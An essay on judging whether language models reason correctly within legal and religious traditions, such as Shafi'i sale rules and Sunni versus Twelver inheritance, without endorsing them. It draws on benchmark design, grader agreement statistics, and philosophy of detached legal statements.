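# Judging whether a model reasons correctly inside a tradition without endorsing that tradition

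## What is being judged, and the tools for judging it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions about what a legal system, a religion or a school of philosophy requires. Each of these is a tradition, meaning a continuing body of texts, authorities and accepted ways of arguing. To test how well a model does this, an evaluator has to judge its answers by the tradition's own standards, even though the evaluator may well think the tradition is mistaken.

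A car dealer might ask a model whether the Shafi'i school allows him to sell a customer a car that he plans to buy next week. The Shafi'i school is one of the four main schools of Sunni Islamic law, each a branch of the tradition with its own authorities and method. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models know Islamic law, includes a question much like the dealer's.

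The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia traces the rule to a hadith, a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words, in which a trader named Hakim bin Hizam describes customers who want goods that he would first have to get from the market. The Prophet tells him not to sell what he does not have. The office adds the jurist al-Ramli's condition that a seller must own the goods or act as the owner's proxy. The dealer does neither. In *Can I Sell a Property Without Owning It First?*, Carr answers a similar question under Shafi'i law, ruling that a seller may not market a distressed property at a markup before owning it.

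So the answer is no, though a good adviser would probably also say what the dealer can do. IslamicMarkets' *Basic Rules of Sale* distinguishes a sale from a promise to sell. Under its rules, a trader may promise to sell goods he does not yet own, and the promise at first binds him only morally. Dar al-Ifta's *Selling what one does not own*, a ruling from Egypt's fatwa authority, describes a merchant who buys the goods first and then sells them to the customer on credit. An evaluator would still have to check either route against Shafi'i authorities before giving a model credit for it.

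### Four questions about one answer

An evaluator could ask four things about the model's reply to the dealer:

1. Does it report the school's rule correctly?
2. Does it apply the rule to the car by the school's method?
3. Is the school right?
4. Does the model endorse the school's view?

To say that a model reasons well inside a tradition, an evaluator has to establish its internal correctness, which consists of correct reporting and correct application. A model can manage one without the other. Suppose a model quotes the hadith and al-Ramli's condition word for word, then tells the dealer to go ahead because he is certain to have the car by Friday. It has reported the rule correctly but misapplied it, since the condition concerns who owns the car at the moment of sale. Or suppose a model answers no because the customer could find a better price elsewhere. An evaluator who looks only for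 the word "no" will pass that answer without learning whether the model can handle the next case.

Whether the school is right is a matter for theologians, jurists of other schools and the dealer himself. An economist might think that the ban costs traders money and protects nobody. Even if she is right, a model that told the dealer his sale was valid under Shafi'i law would still be mistaken. Whether the model endorses the rule is also a separate question. It might call the rule sensible or outdated, or offer no view, and its marks for internal correctness should be the same. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called claims made from a point of view that the speaker need not share "detached statements".

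The dealer's mention of a school matters because schools disagree. In a slightly different case, a man sells his uncle's car without asking, and the uncle agrees to it the next day. According to WikiShia, an online encyclopedia of Shi'i Islam, Hanafi and Maliki jurists accept such a sale once the owner consents, while Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists hold it void from the start. Without a named school, the question has no single right answer. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), another test of models' Islamic knowledge, lists this pluralism among the main difficulties of testing models on Islamic jurisprudence. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that evaluators must judge reasoning within each school's methodology.

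People already ask general-purpose models a great many questions of this sort. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures. Over the year to September 2026, about 45% of those requests concerned Islam and 34% Christianity. Some 22 million a week were about studying religious texts, and another 16 million about practices and holidays. OpenAI's researchers wrote that people want to understand "how their traditions approach particular questions", which is a request for internal correctness. They also wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". That role is hard to avoid, because a further 16 million or so requests a week concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance, and some of those users presumably want to hear what is true. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) describes millions of people using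 chatbots that present themselves as spiritual guides or even deities.

In Islamic law, a religious question is often also a legal one. The dealer, for example, wants to know whether his contract is valid. Elmahjub and colleagues report that a council of Nahdatul Ulama in Indonesia forbids chatbots from issuing fatwas, and that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet whatever a model produces on religious matters. Malaysian scholars have recommended that a system either name the school it follows or give answers from several sources. In secular law, researchers have tested general models such as GPT-4 and research tools built for lawyers on questions about court decisions, and found frequent errors in both.

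### From an answer to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that evaluators put to every model under the same conditions and score in the same way. IslamicLegalBench has 718 questions, based on 38 legal texts from seven schools. A model's overall score mostly measures how well it reports, because 509 of the questions fall into the class that the researchers call low complexity, such as who wrote a book or which school it belongs to. Of these, 267 ask only whether a named book discusses a named concept. Just 12 questions in the benchmark ask a model to apply a rule to new facts, as with the car, so a single answer changes a model's score on that task by over eight percentage points.

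Evaluators score a model against an answer key, which records an answer to each question. In a multiple-choice test like *IslamicMMLU*, which has 10,013 questions, each entry can simply be the correct option. For an open question, it is a short text. One entry in IslamicLegalBench concerns *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods that the seller will deliver later, and a recognised exception to the rule that stopped the car dealer. According to the key, Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required the contract to state six things: the type, variety, description and quantity of the goods, the due date, and the sum paid. A single expert, an associate professor of Islamic law, read the 38 books and wrote the 271 question-and-answer pairs from which the whole benchmark was developed. The researchers thought a second reader was unnecessary at that stage because the expert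 was extracting answers directly from the sources. That seems optimistic, since any passage the expert misread would have put an error in the key, which would now count against every model that understands the passage correctly.

Open answers vary in wording and length, so graders also need a rubric, a list of criteria for earning credit. Elmahjub and colleagues give 2 to an answer that contains every core element of the key, 1 to an answer that contains some of them, and 0 to an answer that contradicts the key or misses the question. A refusal gets −1, although they regard a refusal as better than a wrong answer. Other rubrics weight criteria separately. A rubric for the car question might give two points for stating the rule, two for noticing that the dealer is neither owner nor proxy, and one for the verdict. Graders can then identify a model that answers no for an irrelevant reason, and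 approval or disapproval of the rule does not affect the score. Elmahjub and colleagues mark only the final answer because their key contains no worked reasoning for comparison. Their scores therefore reflect a model's method only where the question asks for a reason and the key supplies one.

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an automated grader, a second language model that scores the first one's answers. Elmahjub and colleagues used OpenAI's o3. It received the question, the entry in the answer key and the model's answer, and returned a score with a short explanation. One question wrongly stated that Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for *salam* and asked for the list. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, including the seller's ability to deliver. The grader compared these with the six in the key and scored the answer 0.

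### Measuring agreement between graders

A score of 0 or 2 means little if another competent grader would have given a different one. To test this, evaluators have two graders mark the same answers separately and compare the marks. Elmahjub and colleagues had two experts in Islamic law mark 140 answers to the more difficult questions. Neither expert saw the other's marks or the automated grader's.

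Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two graders' scores rise and fall together. If one grader always marks one point below the other, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match. The share of answers to which both graders give the same mark measures agreement more directly, but it is misleadingly high when one mark is much more common than the rest. Two graders who pass nearly every answer will agree on nearly all of them, even if they assign the marks without reading the answers.

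Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the graders reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1. Agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative number.

In an invented example, two graders mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Each passes 80, and they give the same mark to 80 answers.

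| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 70 | 10 |
| First grader fails | 10 | 10 |

Observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each still passed 80% of answers but picked them at random. Both would pass the same answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

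That is much less impressive than 80%. As the table shows, at least one grader failed 30 of the answers, but both failed only 10 of those, so their grades would be little help to anyone who wanted to know which answers were wrong. If each grader had passed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. The same raw agreement can therefore give quite different kappas, so it is risky to compare kappas across benchmarks with different pass rates.

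The two experts who marked the IslamicLegalBench answers reached a kappa of 0.73 on the scores, which means their agreement was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. Elmahjub and colleagues report a kappa of 0.816 for overall agreement among the experts and the automated grader, but mistakenly restate it as 81.6% agreement. Kappa is not a percentage of answers, and treating it as one understates their result. If chance agreement were 0.40, for example, a kappa of 0.816 would mean identical marks on about 89% of answers. A more serious limitation is that the experts and the automated grader all worked from the same instructions and the same key, so their agreement is evidence that they read the key alike. If the key misstated Abu Hanifa's conditions, they could agree perfectly and still be wrong about Hanafi law.

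Plain kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad. That is reasonable for pass and fail. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2 it is less so, because graders who give an answer 1 and 2 are closer together than graders who give it 0 and 2. Quadratic weighting counts each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores, so that a gap of two points weighs four times as much as a gap of one:

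weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose two graders each give 30 answers a 0, 40 answers a 1 and 30 answers a 2, and they disagree on 20 of the 100. Plain kappa is about 0.70 wherever the disagreements fall. Weighted kappa here compares the average squared gap between the two graders' scores with the gap expected by chance, which is 1.2. If all 20 disagreements are one point wide, the observed average is 0.2 and weighted kappa is about 0.83. If all 20 are between 0 and 2, the observed average is 0.8 and weighted kappa is about 0.33. In the second case, the graders have a real dispute about what counts as a correct answer, which plain kappa would not show.

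The weights make sense only when the scores have a real order. In the IslamicLegalBench rubric, a refusal scores −1, three steps from a correct answer and one step from an incorrect one, even though the researchers prefer refusals to errors. Quadratic weighting would treat a disagreement between "refused" and "correct" as nine times as serious as one between "refused" and "incorrect", only because refusals are labelled −1. To use it there, an evaluator would first have to remove the refusals and treat them separately.

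## Stating what a tradition implies without asserting it

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made the distinction between internal and external points of view on rules central to *The Concept of Law* (1961). A driver who tells her passenger "you have to stop here" at a red light is applying a rule from the internal point of view. She accepts the rule, guides her own driving by it and criticises people who break it. A visiting sociologist who notes that drivers in this country stop at red lights takes the external point of view and can describe the rule without accepting it.

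Carpentier's *Legal Statements* distinguishes two sorts of external statement. A radical one records only behaviour and its consequences, such as how often drivers stop at a red light and what happens to those who don't. A moderate one reports that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop. Officials in a legal system accept what Hart called a rule of recognition, a test of which rules count as law. A parking ban is valid if it passes that test, so people need not accept each rule separately.

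A model could tell the car dealer that other traders avoid sales like his, that Shafi'i jurists regard them as void, or that his own sale would be void. He wants a verdict on his own sale, but no jurist has considered his car, so reporting what jurists think does not give him one. The model has to apply the jurists' rule itself, as an insider would. Under Hart's original scheme, that makes it look like someone who accepts the rule.

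### The anarchist and the vegetarian's friend

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen described a speaker who fits neither point of view. He held that people who treat a legal system as binding presuppose a "basic norm", roughly that one ought to obey its constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains that he thought this presupposition optional, so an anarchist can reject it and see only power relations. But Kelsen also wrote that an anarchist law professor could describe the law as a system of valid norms "without having to approve of this law".

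Carpentier recounts two suggestions that Hart put to Kelsen about what a law professor is doing when she tells her students that a tenant ought to pay. The first, which Kelsen rejected, was that she only mentions the law's words, as if in quotation marks. The second was that she resembles an interpreter in a prison camp. When a German officer orders the prisoners to stand up, the interpreter calls out "Stand up!" in English. He uses the words rather than mentioning them, but the order is not his. The legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin objected that a translation does not describe the original. The comparison also fails in a more practical way, because an interpreter passes on orders that someone has already given, while a law professor often has to work out what the law requires in a case that nobody has decided.

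Joseph Raz thought that the professor was making a third kind of statement. *Detached Statements* (McBride 2017) quotes his two best-known examples. In one, Raz goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and warns him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz is not a vegetarian and does not think the meat is a reason to avoid the dish. He is telling his friend what ought to be done from a vegetarian's point of view. Another vegetarian could use the same words to say what she herself thinks he ought to do. Raz called her statement committed and his own detached. Either warning can be checked by finding out whether the dish contains meat.

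In the other example, an Orthodox Jew who knows little rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in it, what he should do. The Catholic's answer states "how things are from the Jewish Orthodox point of view". Both men know that it is not what the Catholic thinks his friend really ought to do.

As Carpentier describes Raz's account, someone making such a statement adopts a point of view without sharing it, and the listener can use the statement in deciding what to do. Raz did not regard such statements as reports about what Jews or vegetarians believe. The dealer wants roughly this kind of statement from a model.

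For law, Raz described the point of view as that of an imaginary "legal man", whose moral beliefs match the law exactly, who knows all the facts and who has worked out everything that follows from the law's ultimate rules. Landay argues in *Why There is No Problem of Normative Legal Language* (2023) that nobody could occupy this position, even in imagination, because legal rules leave some cases open. He cites *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company*, in which a thief stole valuables from a steamboat passenger's cabin. Innkeepers were liable for thefts from guests' rooms, and railways were not liable for thefts from sleeping berths. No rule covered steamboats, so the legal man could not have deduced an answer.

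This seems to be a stronger objection to the legal man than to detached statements. A well-informed lawyer who rejected the whole system could still have told the passenger that the question was open and set out the arguments for treating his cabin like a room at an inn. Where the tradition has not settled the matter, a grader should accept an answer like this and mark down a model that invents a firm ruling.

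### Is there anything detached to check?

The legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida argues that the notion of a detached statement cannot be made to work. Landay presents his argument as a dilemma. Raz thought that a detached speaker talks on the assumption that the rules are justified. But a lawyer gives the same information to a client who respects the law, a client who despises it and a curious scholar. The assumption doesn't affect whether her statement is true, so there is no point in making it. If the assumption instead supplies the whole content of the statement, the Catholic is telling his friend that, from an Orthodox point of view, he ought to do as the Torah requires. The friend already knew that and wanted to hear that the Torah requires some particular act, which anyone can say without adopting a point of view.

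If Duarte d'Almeida is right, a grader's job becomes simpler, because she can ignore whose voice the model was using and check whether the Torah, as rabbinical law interprets it, requires the act. She would still have to judge interpretation. Landay points out that where the law is in dispute, the Catholic may personally favour one reading. He is then committed to thinking it the best reading available to an Orthodox Jew, but he is not committed to Orthodox Judaism. Models often have to choose between readings too, and a grader can ask them to defend their choice by the tradition's methods.

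Another argument counts against any theory on which every legal statement expresses the speaker's acceptance of the law. The philosopher G.E. Moore observed that "It is raining, but I do not believe it" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who sincerely assert something express a belief in it. If "legally, you ought to fill in a tax return" expressed acceptance of tax law in the same way, then "legally you ought to, but I do not accept that law" should sound just as absurd. It doesn't, and lawyers can say such things without confusing their clients.

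Mullins (2018), in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, gives a different account of why people so often hear approval in such statements. He treats the approval as a conversational implicature, which is a suggestion listeners draw from a remark and the speaker can cancel without contradiction. For example, "Some of the students passed" suggests that some failed, but a teacher can add "in fact, they all did". Mullins argues that an "ought" statement similarly suggests that the rule reflects the speaker's own commitments, unless her words or the context cancel the suggestion. Landay reports Mullins's test sentence, "Legally you ought to, but I don't think you have reason to", and objects that fear of a fine is already a reason, so the speaker can sensibly deny only that the listener has *sufficient* reason.

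Someone who states what a tradition implies without endorsing it still vouches for their account of the tradition. It would therefore be absurd to say, "Shafi'i law makes the sale void, but I do not believe that it does." A grader should give no credit to a model that states the school's rule and then declines to vouch for that account of the rule.

Hart later accepted Raz's category, somewhat reluctantly, but Kevin Toh has defended Hart's approach against Raz. On Toh's reading, someone who makes an internal legal statement expresses acceptance of the norm she takes to be the rule of recognition, and presupposes that her community generally accepts and follows it. He treats such committed statements as the standard case. This leaves room for detached statements as a derivative case, in which the speaker talks like someone who accepts the norm and makes the same presupposition about the community,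 but without expressing acceptance. A grader who followed this approach would check whether the model had used the test that members of the tradition use to decide what counts as law. An answer could reach the correct Hanafi verdict and still fail if the model drew it from a source that Hanafi jurists do not recognise.

### "If you intend to follow this tradition"

McBride keeps Raz's examples but proposes a new logical form for them. Let I stand for "you intend to act in accordance with Orthodox Judaism", D for "you do what rabbinical law requires here", and O for "you ought". A philosopher who thinks that the Catholic's advice contains a hidden "if" could put the "ought" in either of two places:

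- narrow scope: if I, then O(D)
- wide scope: O(if I, then D)

On the narrow reading, once the man forms the intention, he really ought to do what rabbinical law requires. McBride rejects this because a person cannot create an obligation just by intending something. Otherwise, someone who intended to be a serial killer would be obliged to murder several people.

The wide reading avoids the problem. The "ought" covers the whole conditional, so the man can satisfy it either by doing the act or by giving up the intention, perhaps because he finds the act abhorrent and reconsiders his faith. O(D) does not follow from O(if I, then D) and I. In standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, it would follow if one added O(I), the premise that he ought to intend to follow Orthodox Judaism. A rabbi would presumably add that premise, and the Catholic's advice differs from the rabbi's only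 in leaving it out.

On McBride's analysis, a grader would check whether rabbinical law requires the act, which he says may take difficult interpretation. The grader would then check that the model did not treat this requirement as settling what the man should do all things considered.

Carpentier notes that Raz himself denied that detached statements were conditionals. Another difficulty is that McBride's form suits advice better than scholarship, because many people who ask about a tradition don't intend to follow it. A historian might want to know how a Hanafi judge in 1600 should have decided an inheritance dispute. She satisfies McBride's requirement whatever she does, because she doesn't intend to follow Hanafi law, yet her question can still have a right answer.

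Evaluators can also make the point of view explicit by putting "according to the law" in front of a statement, but they need to place it carefully. In *According to law*, Perry (2023) considers arguments that mix legal claims with ordinary ones. If all and only people over 18 have a legal right to vote, and a certain woman has that right, then she is over 18. But if the premises only state what is the case *according to law*, the conclusion about her actual age no longer follows. Similarly, if the law presumes a missing sailor dead after a number of years, he is dead according to the law but may still be alive. A model can reason correctly within a tradition and then go wrong by dropping the prefix from its conclusion.

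Philosophers still disagree about what "ought" and "obligation" mean in law. Wodak (2025), in *Law's Language*, evaluates four leading theories and argues that such words are not a problem for legal positivists, who hold that social facts determine what the law is. A grader does not have to wait for this debate to be settled. Duarte d'Almeida and McBride disagree about almost everything else in the Catholic's advice, but both accept that its correctness depends on what rabbinical law requires, not on what the Catholic believes about God.

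### Whether an outsider can judge at all

So far we have assumed that the Catholic is an expert, but some philosophers doubt that an outsider can fully understand a tradition. The legal philosopher Roger Shiner complained that a theory built on detached statements misses how law works in the lives of people who are committed to it. *Shiner on ‘Detached Legal Statements’* (1995) defends Raz by arguing that to report the content of a law, a speaker has to understand how people ordinarily use words such as "duty" but does not have to endorse the law's force.

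Peter Winch, a British philosopher, had made a stronger claim in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that an observer needs a rule for what counts as the same to say that two people are doing the same thing, and that in the study of human life the relevant rules belong to the people being studied. In a parable in Luke's gospel, a Pharisee thanks God that he is better than other men, while a tax collector begs for mercy. Winch held that whether both men are praying is a religious question, which a sociologist has to answer by religious criteria. He also said that a sociologist of religion must have some religious feeling. Taken literally, that would bar many atheists from grading a model's answer about prayer.

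Winch's later essay discusses the Azande of central Africa, who believed that witchcraft passes from parent to child. The anthropologist E.E. Evans-Pritchard observed that a few proven cases should therefore make everyone in a clan a witch, but the Azande did not draw that conclusion. Winch replied that they had no theoretical interest in the matter, and that a European who pressed the contradiction was raising a concern of his own, not theirs. A grader could easily make the same mistake by marking an answer wrong because it stops where the tradition's members would stop.

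Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that standards of rationality develop within traditions, and that no neutral standard exists by which to judge between them. He also thought that some of what people say in one tradition cannot be translated into the language of another. But he allowed that a person can learn a rival tradition's language as a "second first language", much as an anthropologist might after years in a community, and can then see what cannot be translated. If he is right, no one can prove by a neutral standard that the Shafi'i school is right about the dealer's car. A grader can still judge whether an answer is correct within the school, because she uses the school's own standards.

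Winch was right that a grader has to use the tradition's criteria. Whether a grader can learn to use them without sharing the faith is partly an empirical question. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, found a way to test it.

Collins and Evans's central idea is interactional expertise, which means fluency in the language of a practice without experience of the practice itself. People acquire it by spending time talking with practitioners, whose own ability Collins and Evans call contributory expertise. In *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021) give the example of criminologists, who do not have to commit crimes.

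To measure interactional expertise, the researchers adapted the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group asks two hidden players written questions. One player belongs to the group and answers honestly, while the other only pretends to belong. The judge decides which is which and rates her confidence from 1 to 4.

Evans and colleagues played the game with students in seven European cities. Active Christians asked the questions and supplied the honest answers. Over twelve rounds of fieldwork, about 2,300 students who did not identify as Christian answered as if they did. New Christian judges then compared the answers, with two judges for each pair. The researchers calculated a pass rate:

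pass rate = 1 − (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + don't know)

A judgment counts as right or wrong only if the judge's confidence was 3 or 4. Lower confidence counts as "don't know". If judges are right 50 times, wrong 20 times and unsure 30 times, the pass rate is 1 − (50 − 20)/100, or 70%. The rate is 0% if judges always spot the pretender with confidence, and about 100% if they guess or are never confident.

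| City | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Palermo | 99% (2012) | none |
| Wrocław | 93% (2011) | none |
| Budapest | 84% (2012) | 59% (2013) |
| Cardiff | 74% (2011) | 61% (2012) |
| Helsinki | 65% (2012) | 64% (2013) |
| Trondheim | 57% (2012) | 38% (2013) |
| Rotterdam | 24% (2012) | 17% (2013) |

Catholic judges in Palermo could hardly tell non-believers from fellow Catholics, while judges in Rotterdam nearly always could. If every judge in the second Rotterdam round had been confident, a rate of 17% would mean that they were right about 92 times in 100. The pretenders in both cities lacked the faith, so lack of faith cannot explain the gap. Evans and colleagues had predicted high rates in Italy and Poland, where religion is visible enough for everyone to pick up its language. They had not predicted the Rotterdam result, which they attribute to orthodox Calvinists nearby who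 have their own schools, newspaper and political party. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it does not fit well with their own table, which lists the Christians in the Rotterdam games as Lutheran.

The results are good evidence against Winch's remark about religious feeling, but weaker evidence that talk alone is enough. Many non-religious students in Palermo had probably gone to Mass as children, so some of them may have been drawing on practice. The judges were also students, not theologians, and they were looking for answers that sounded like a believer's. A pretender could pass by describing a dull sermon convincingly while knowing very little doctrine, and so could a model.

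Most of the Rotterdam students did not learn how members of a religious community talk by living near them. An evaluator recruiting an outsider as a grader should therefore ask for evidence that the outsider can handle the tradition's arguments. The evaluator should probably ask insiders for the same evidence, since Raz's Orthodox Jew was sincere but still had to consult a Catholic.

### Wording the question and the answer

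If Mullins is right, an answer with no marker misleads unless its wording or context cancels the suggestion of approval. Suppose the dealer asks, "Under Shafi'i law, may I sell a car that I plan to buy next week?" The model can reply, "No, you must own it first," because the question has already set the point of view. If he leaves out "Under Shafi'i law," the same reply could mean that the sale is dishonest, that it is illegal where he lives, or that some school of Islamic law forbids it.

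Words that traditions share with everyday morality make it harder to state what a tradition implies without asserting it. Bix's *What Does Law Claim?* quotes a warning from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes that people easily slide from the legal sense of words like "rights" and "duties" into the moral sense without noticing. The same can happen with "forbidden" and "permitted" in religious law. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by naming the tradition, and the school if schools differ, and by asking what its rules require instead of what is right. For example, "Can a divorced Catholic remarry?" is a poor test question. A better one is "Under the Catholic Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law, may a man whose first marriage the Church regards as valid marry another woman in church while his first wife is alive?" This version names the source and supplies the facts the answer depends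 on.

Models can also mark the point of view too heavily. Landay observes that an unnecessary "legally" can suggest that the speaker disagrees with the law, and that defence lawyers sometimes use it this way on purpose. A model that writes "Shafi'i jurists claim" in every sentence will sound as if it doubts them. Graders who reward disclaimers will get more of them without getting more accurate answers. A model usually needs to name the school only at the start and wherever the point of view changes.

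A shift from stating a tradition's rule to giving advice is easy to miss. "Under Shafi'i law the sale is void. You should buy the car first" begins with the school's rule and ends with advice that could be religious, legal or commercial. "To make a sale that the school accepts, buy the car first" makes clear that the advice is about meeting the school's requirements. A model may also add that it finds the rule outdated. On Raz's analysis, it would be making a detached statement about the law and a committed one about its merits, and the two would not contradict each other.

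Users also forward answers without the question. If the dealer sends "No, the sale would be void" to a business partner who follows another school, the partner cannot tell whose rule it is. "Under Shafi'i law, the sale would be void" is only two words longer and makes the source of the rule clear.

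## Finding the standard of correctness in law and religious law

A grader who reads the words "under Shafi'i law" knows whose standard to apply, but she still has to find out what that standard is. Looking up the relevant verse or statute is often not enough. For example, Muslim jurists have disagreed about one inheritance case since the seventh century, even though they all accept the relevant verses.

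### One estate, two correct divisions

A woman dies, leaving a husband and two full sisters but no children, brothers, or living parents or grandparents. After her family has paid for the funeral and settled her debts and bequests, 84,000 dirhams remain. Under the Qur'an's rules, the husband of a childless woman takes half of her estate, and two or more sisters without a brother take two-thirds between them. These shares add up to seven-sixths of the estate, so the heirs' claims total 98,000 dirhams, 14,000 more than remains.

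According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Inheritance ii. Islamic Period*, the four Sunni schools reduce every share in proportion, a method called *'awl*. With a common denominator, the husband's share is 3/6 and the sisters' is 4/6. The numerators add up to seven, so the jurists divide the estate into seven parts instead of six. The husband gets 3/7 and the sisters get 4/7. Jurists of Twelver Shi'ism, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, reject *'awl*. They give the husband his full half and the sisters the other half.

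| Division | Husband | Each sister | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares before any adjustment | 42,000 | 28,000 | 98,000 |
| Four Sunni schools | 36,000 | 24,000 | 84,000 |
| Twelver Shi'i law | 42,000 | 21,000 | 84,000 |
| Error in both | 28,000 | 28,000 | 84,000 |

Legislators have enacted both solutions. Under the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law No. 28 On Personal Status* (2005), courts reduced all the shares in proportion. Iran's Civil Code, translated as the Iran Data Portal's *Inheritance Law*, follows the Twelver rule, under which the husband receives half of the original estate and the full sisters bear the shortfall.

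In the last row of the table, the sisters take their full two-thirds and the husband gets the rest. The shares add up, but no school in Encyclopaedia Iranica's survey divides the estate this way. A grader who accepted any division that added up, because the schools disagree, would wrongly accept this one. A grader using an answer key with only one entry would reject one of the two correct answers.

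Correct figures do not always show which rules a model used. Jurists of the Zahiri school, a literalist school outside the four, reduce only the shares of children and of full or paternal siblings, so here they reach the same division as the Twelvers. If the dead woman also had a full brother, the two-thirds rule would no longer apply, and Sunni and Twelver jurists would agree that the husband takes 42,000 dirhams and the siblings share the rest, with 21,000 for the brother and 10,500 for each sister. A model that has learned only that Sunnis scale the shares and Shi'is do not could easily scale them here by mistake.

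### Sources and their order

Both sides accept the verses that set the shares, so the grader has to look at what else they accept. Islamweb, a site that publishes Sunni religious rulings, traces *'awl* to a woman who left a husband and two sisters early in the reign of Umar, the second caliph. Umar told the Prophet's companions that he could not pay either the husband or the sisters in full without giving the other less than their due. In the best-known account, the Prophet's uncle al-Abbas suggested reducing every share. Islamweb concedes that no hadith describes the Prophet doing this. It relies instead on a hadith in which he tells Muslims to follow the rightly guided caliphs and another in which he says that his community will never agree on an error.

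The second hadith makes consensus a source of law, so it matters whose agreement counts. After Umar's death, the companion Ibn Abbas rejected *'awl*. Islamweb quotes the jurist Ibn Qudama, who died in 1223, as saying he knew of nobody in his time who still held that opinion. By then, Twelver jurists had been teaching for well over two centuries that judges must not scale down the shares. Ibn Qudama was presumably counting only Sunni jurists. An evaluator who took his remark to cover all Islamic law would mark the Twelver answer wrong.

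Twelver jurists attribute their doctrine mainly to Ali, whom they regard as the first imam. They also argue that heirs who can gain when an estate has a surplus should bear the loss when it falls short. A husband normally cannot gain from a surplus, so he keeps his half, and the sisters, who can, bear the loss.

Sometimes a whole branch of the law depends on one hadith. If a man leaves a daughter and a brother, Sunni jurists give them half each, while Twelver jurists give the daughter everything. *Al-Ta'ib*, which argues the Twelver side, traces the difference to a hadith that awards whatever remains after the fixed shares to the nearest male relative. Sunni jurists accept it, but Twelver jurists consider one of its narrators, Tawus, unreliable. On this account, either side would have agreed with the other if it had judged Tawus differently. Some Lebanese families with only daughters have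 moved from Sunni to Shi'i law to keep brothers and uncles from sharing the estate.

Schools can also accept the same sources but rank them differently. Suppose a man dies, leaving only his paternal grandfather and a full brother. The Qur'an has a rule for brothers but never mentions grandfathers, who ranked high among male relatives in older Arab custom. Hanafi jurists cite a saying that a grandfather is like a father when the father is absent, and give him the whole estate. Shafi'i, Maliki and Hanbali jurists try to respect both principles and give each man half. An evaluator who listed the accepted sources without their order could not have predicted either result. The order may also vary by subject within a school. Elmahjub and colleagues note that jurists stay closer to the text on worship and give more weight to public welfare in commerce.

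No court decides such disputes for all Sunni Muslims, but states often decide them for their own judges. Under the Emirati law of 2005, a judge who found no provision on a matter had to apply the prevailing Maliki opinion, then the Hanbali, then the Shafi'i and finally the Hanafi. The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree-Law No. (41) of 2024* replaced that list. A judge now looks for the most appropriate solution in Islamic law "as interest requires", and then turns to custom. According to *The Personal Status Regimes in the UAE*, the new law took effect on 15 April 2025. Maliki law itself did not change, but a question about Emirati law now needs a date. Where the statute has no provision, a question that once had one correct answer may now have several defensible ones.

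Secular systems differ over sources too. In England, a higher court's decision is law for the courts below it. In France, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the law of civil wrongs formally consists of five short articles of the civil code, and a judgment that cites none of them is legally flawed. Lawyers routinely cite earlier cases in argument, but the judgments do not mention them. A model that drafted a French judgment based only on an earlier case would make a legal error, even if the right party won.

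### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

Once an evaluator has the rules, it is tempting to treat the rest as deduction. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Legal conclusions often do not survive in this way. The Iranian code contains two rules about husbands that show the difficulty:

- r1: if a wife dies childless, her husband takes half of her estate
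- r2: if a husband intentionally killed his wife, he takes nothing from her estate
- priority: r2 > r1, meaning that r2 prevails where both apply

| Known facts | Rules in play | Husband's share |
|---|---|---|
| She died childless | r1 | half |
| She died childless, and he killed her intentionally | r1 and r2, and r2 prevails | nothing |
| As above, but he acted in justified self-defence | r1 only, because the defence disables r2 | half |

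Rule r1 is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. A judge who knows only that the wife died childless is right to award the husband half, and to withdraw the award on learning that he killed her. If r1 were a strict universal statement, the husband would take half regardless of any other facts. If r2 were also strict, the two rules would together imply that a husband who killed his wife takes both half and nothing. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so one could also prove that the estate belongs to a neighbour.

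A defender of deduction could write the exceptions into the rule, so that the husband takes half if his wife died childless and he did not kill her, or killed her only in self-defence. Some rules already include such conditions, like the one that gives sisters two-thirds only if they have no brother. But if every exception were written in, a judge would have to establish that the husband had not killed his wife before giving him anything. In practice, judges award the half unless someone alleges that he killed her. The longer rule also requires a complete list of exceptions, and in many traditions nobody has one.

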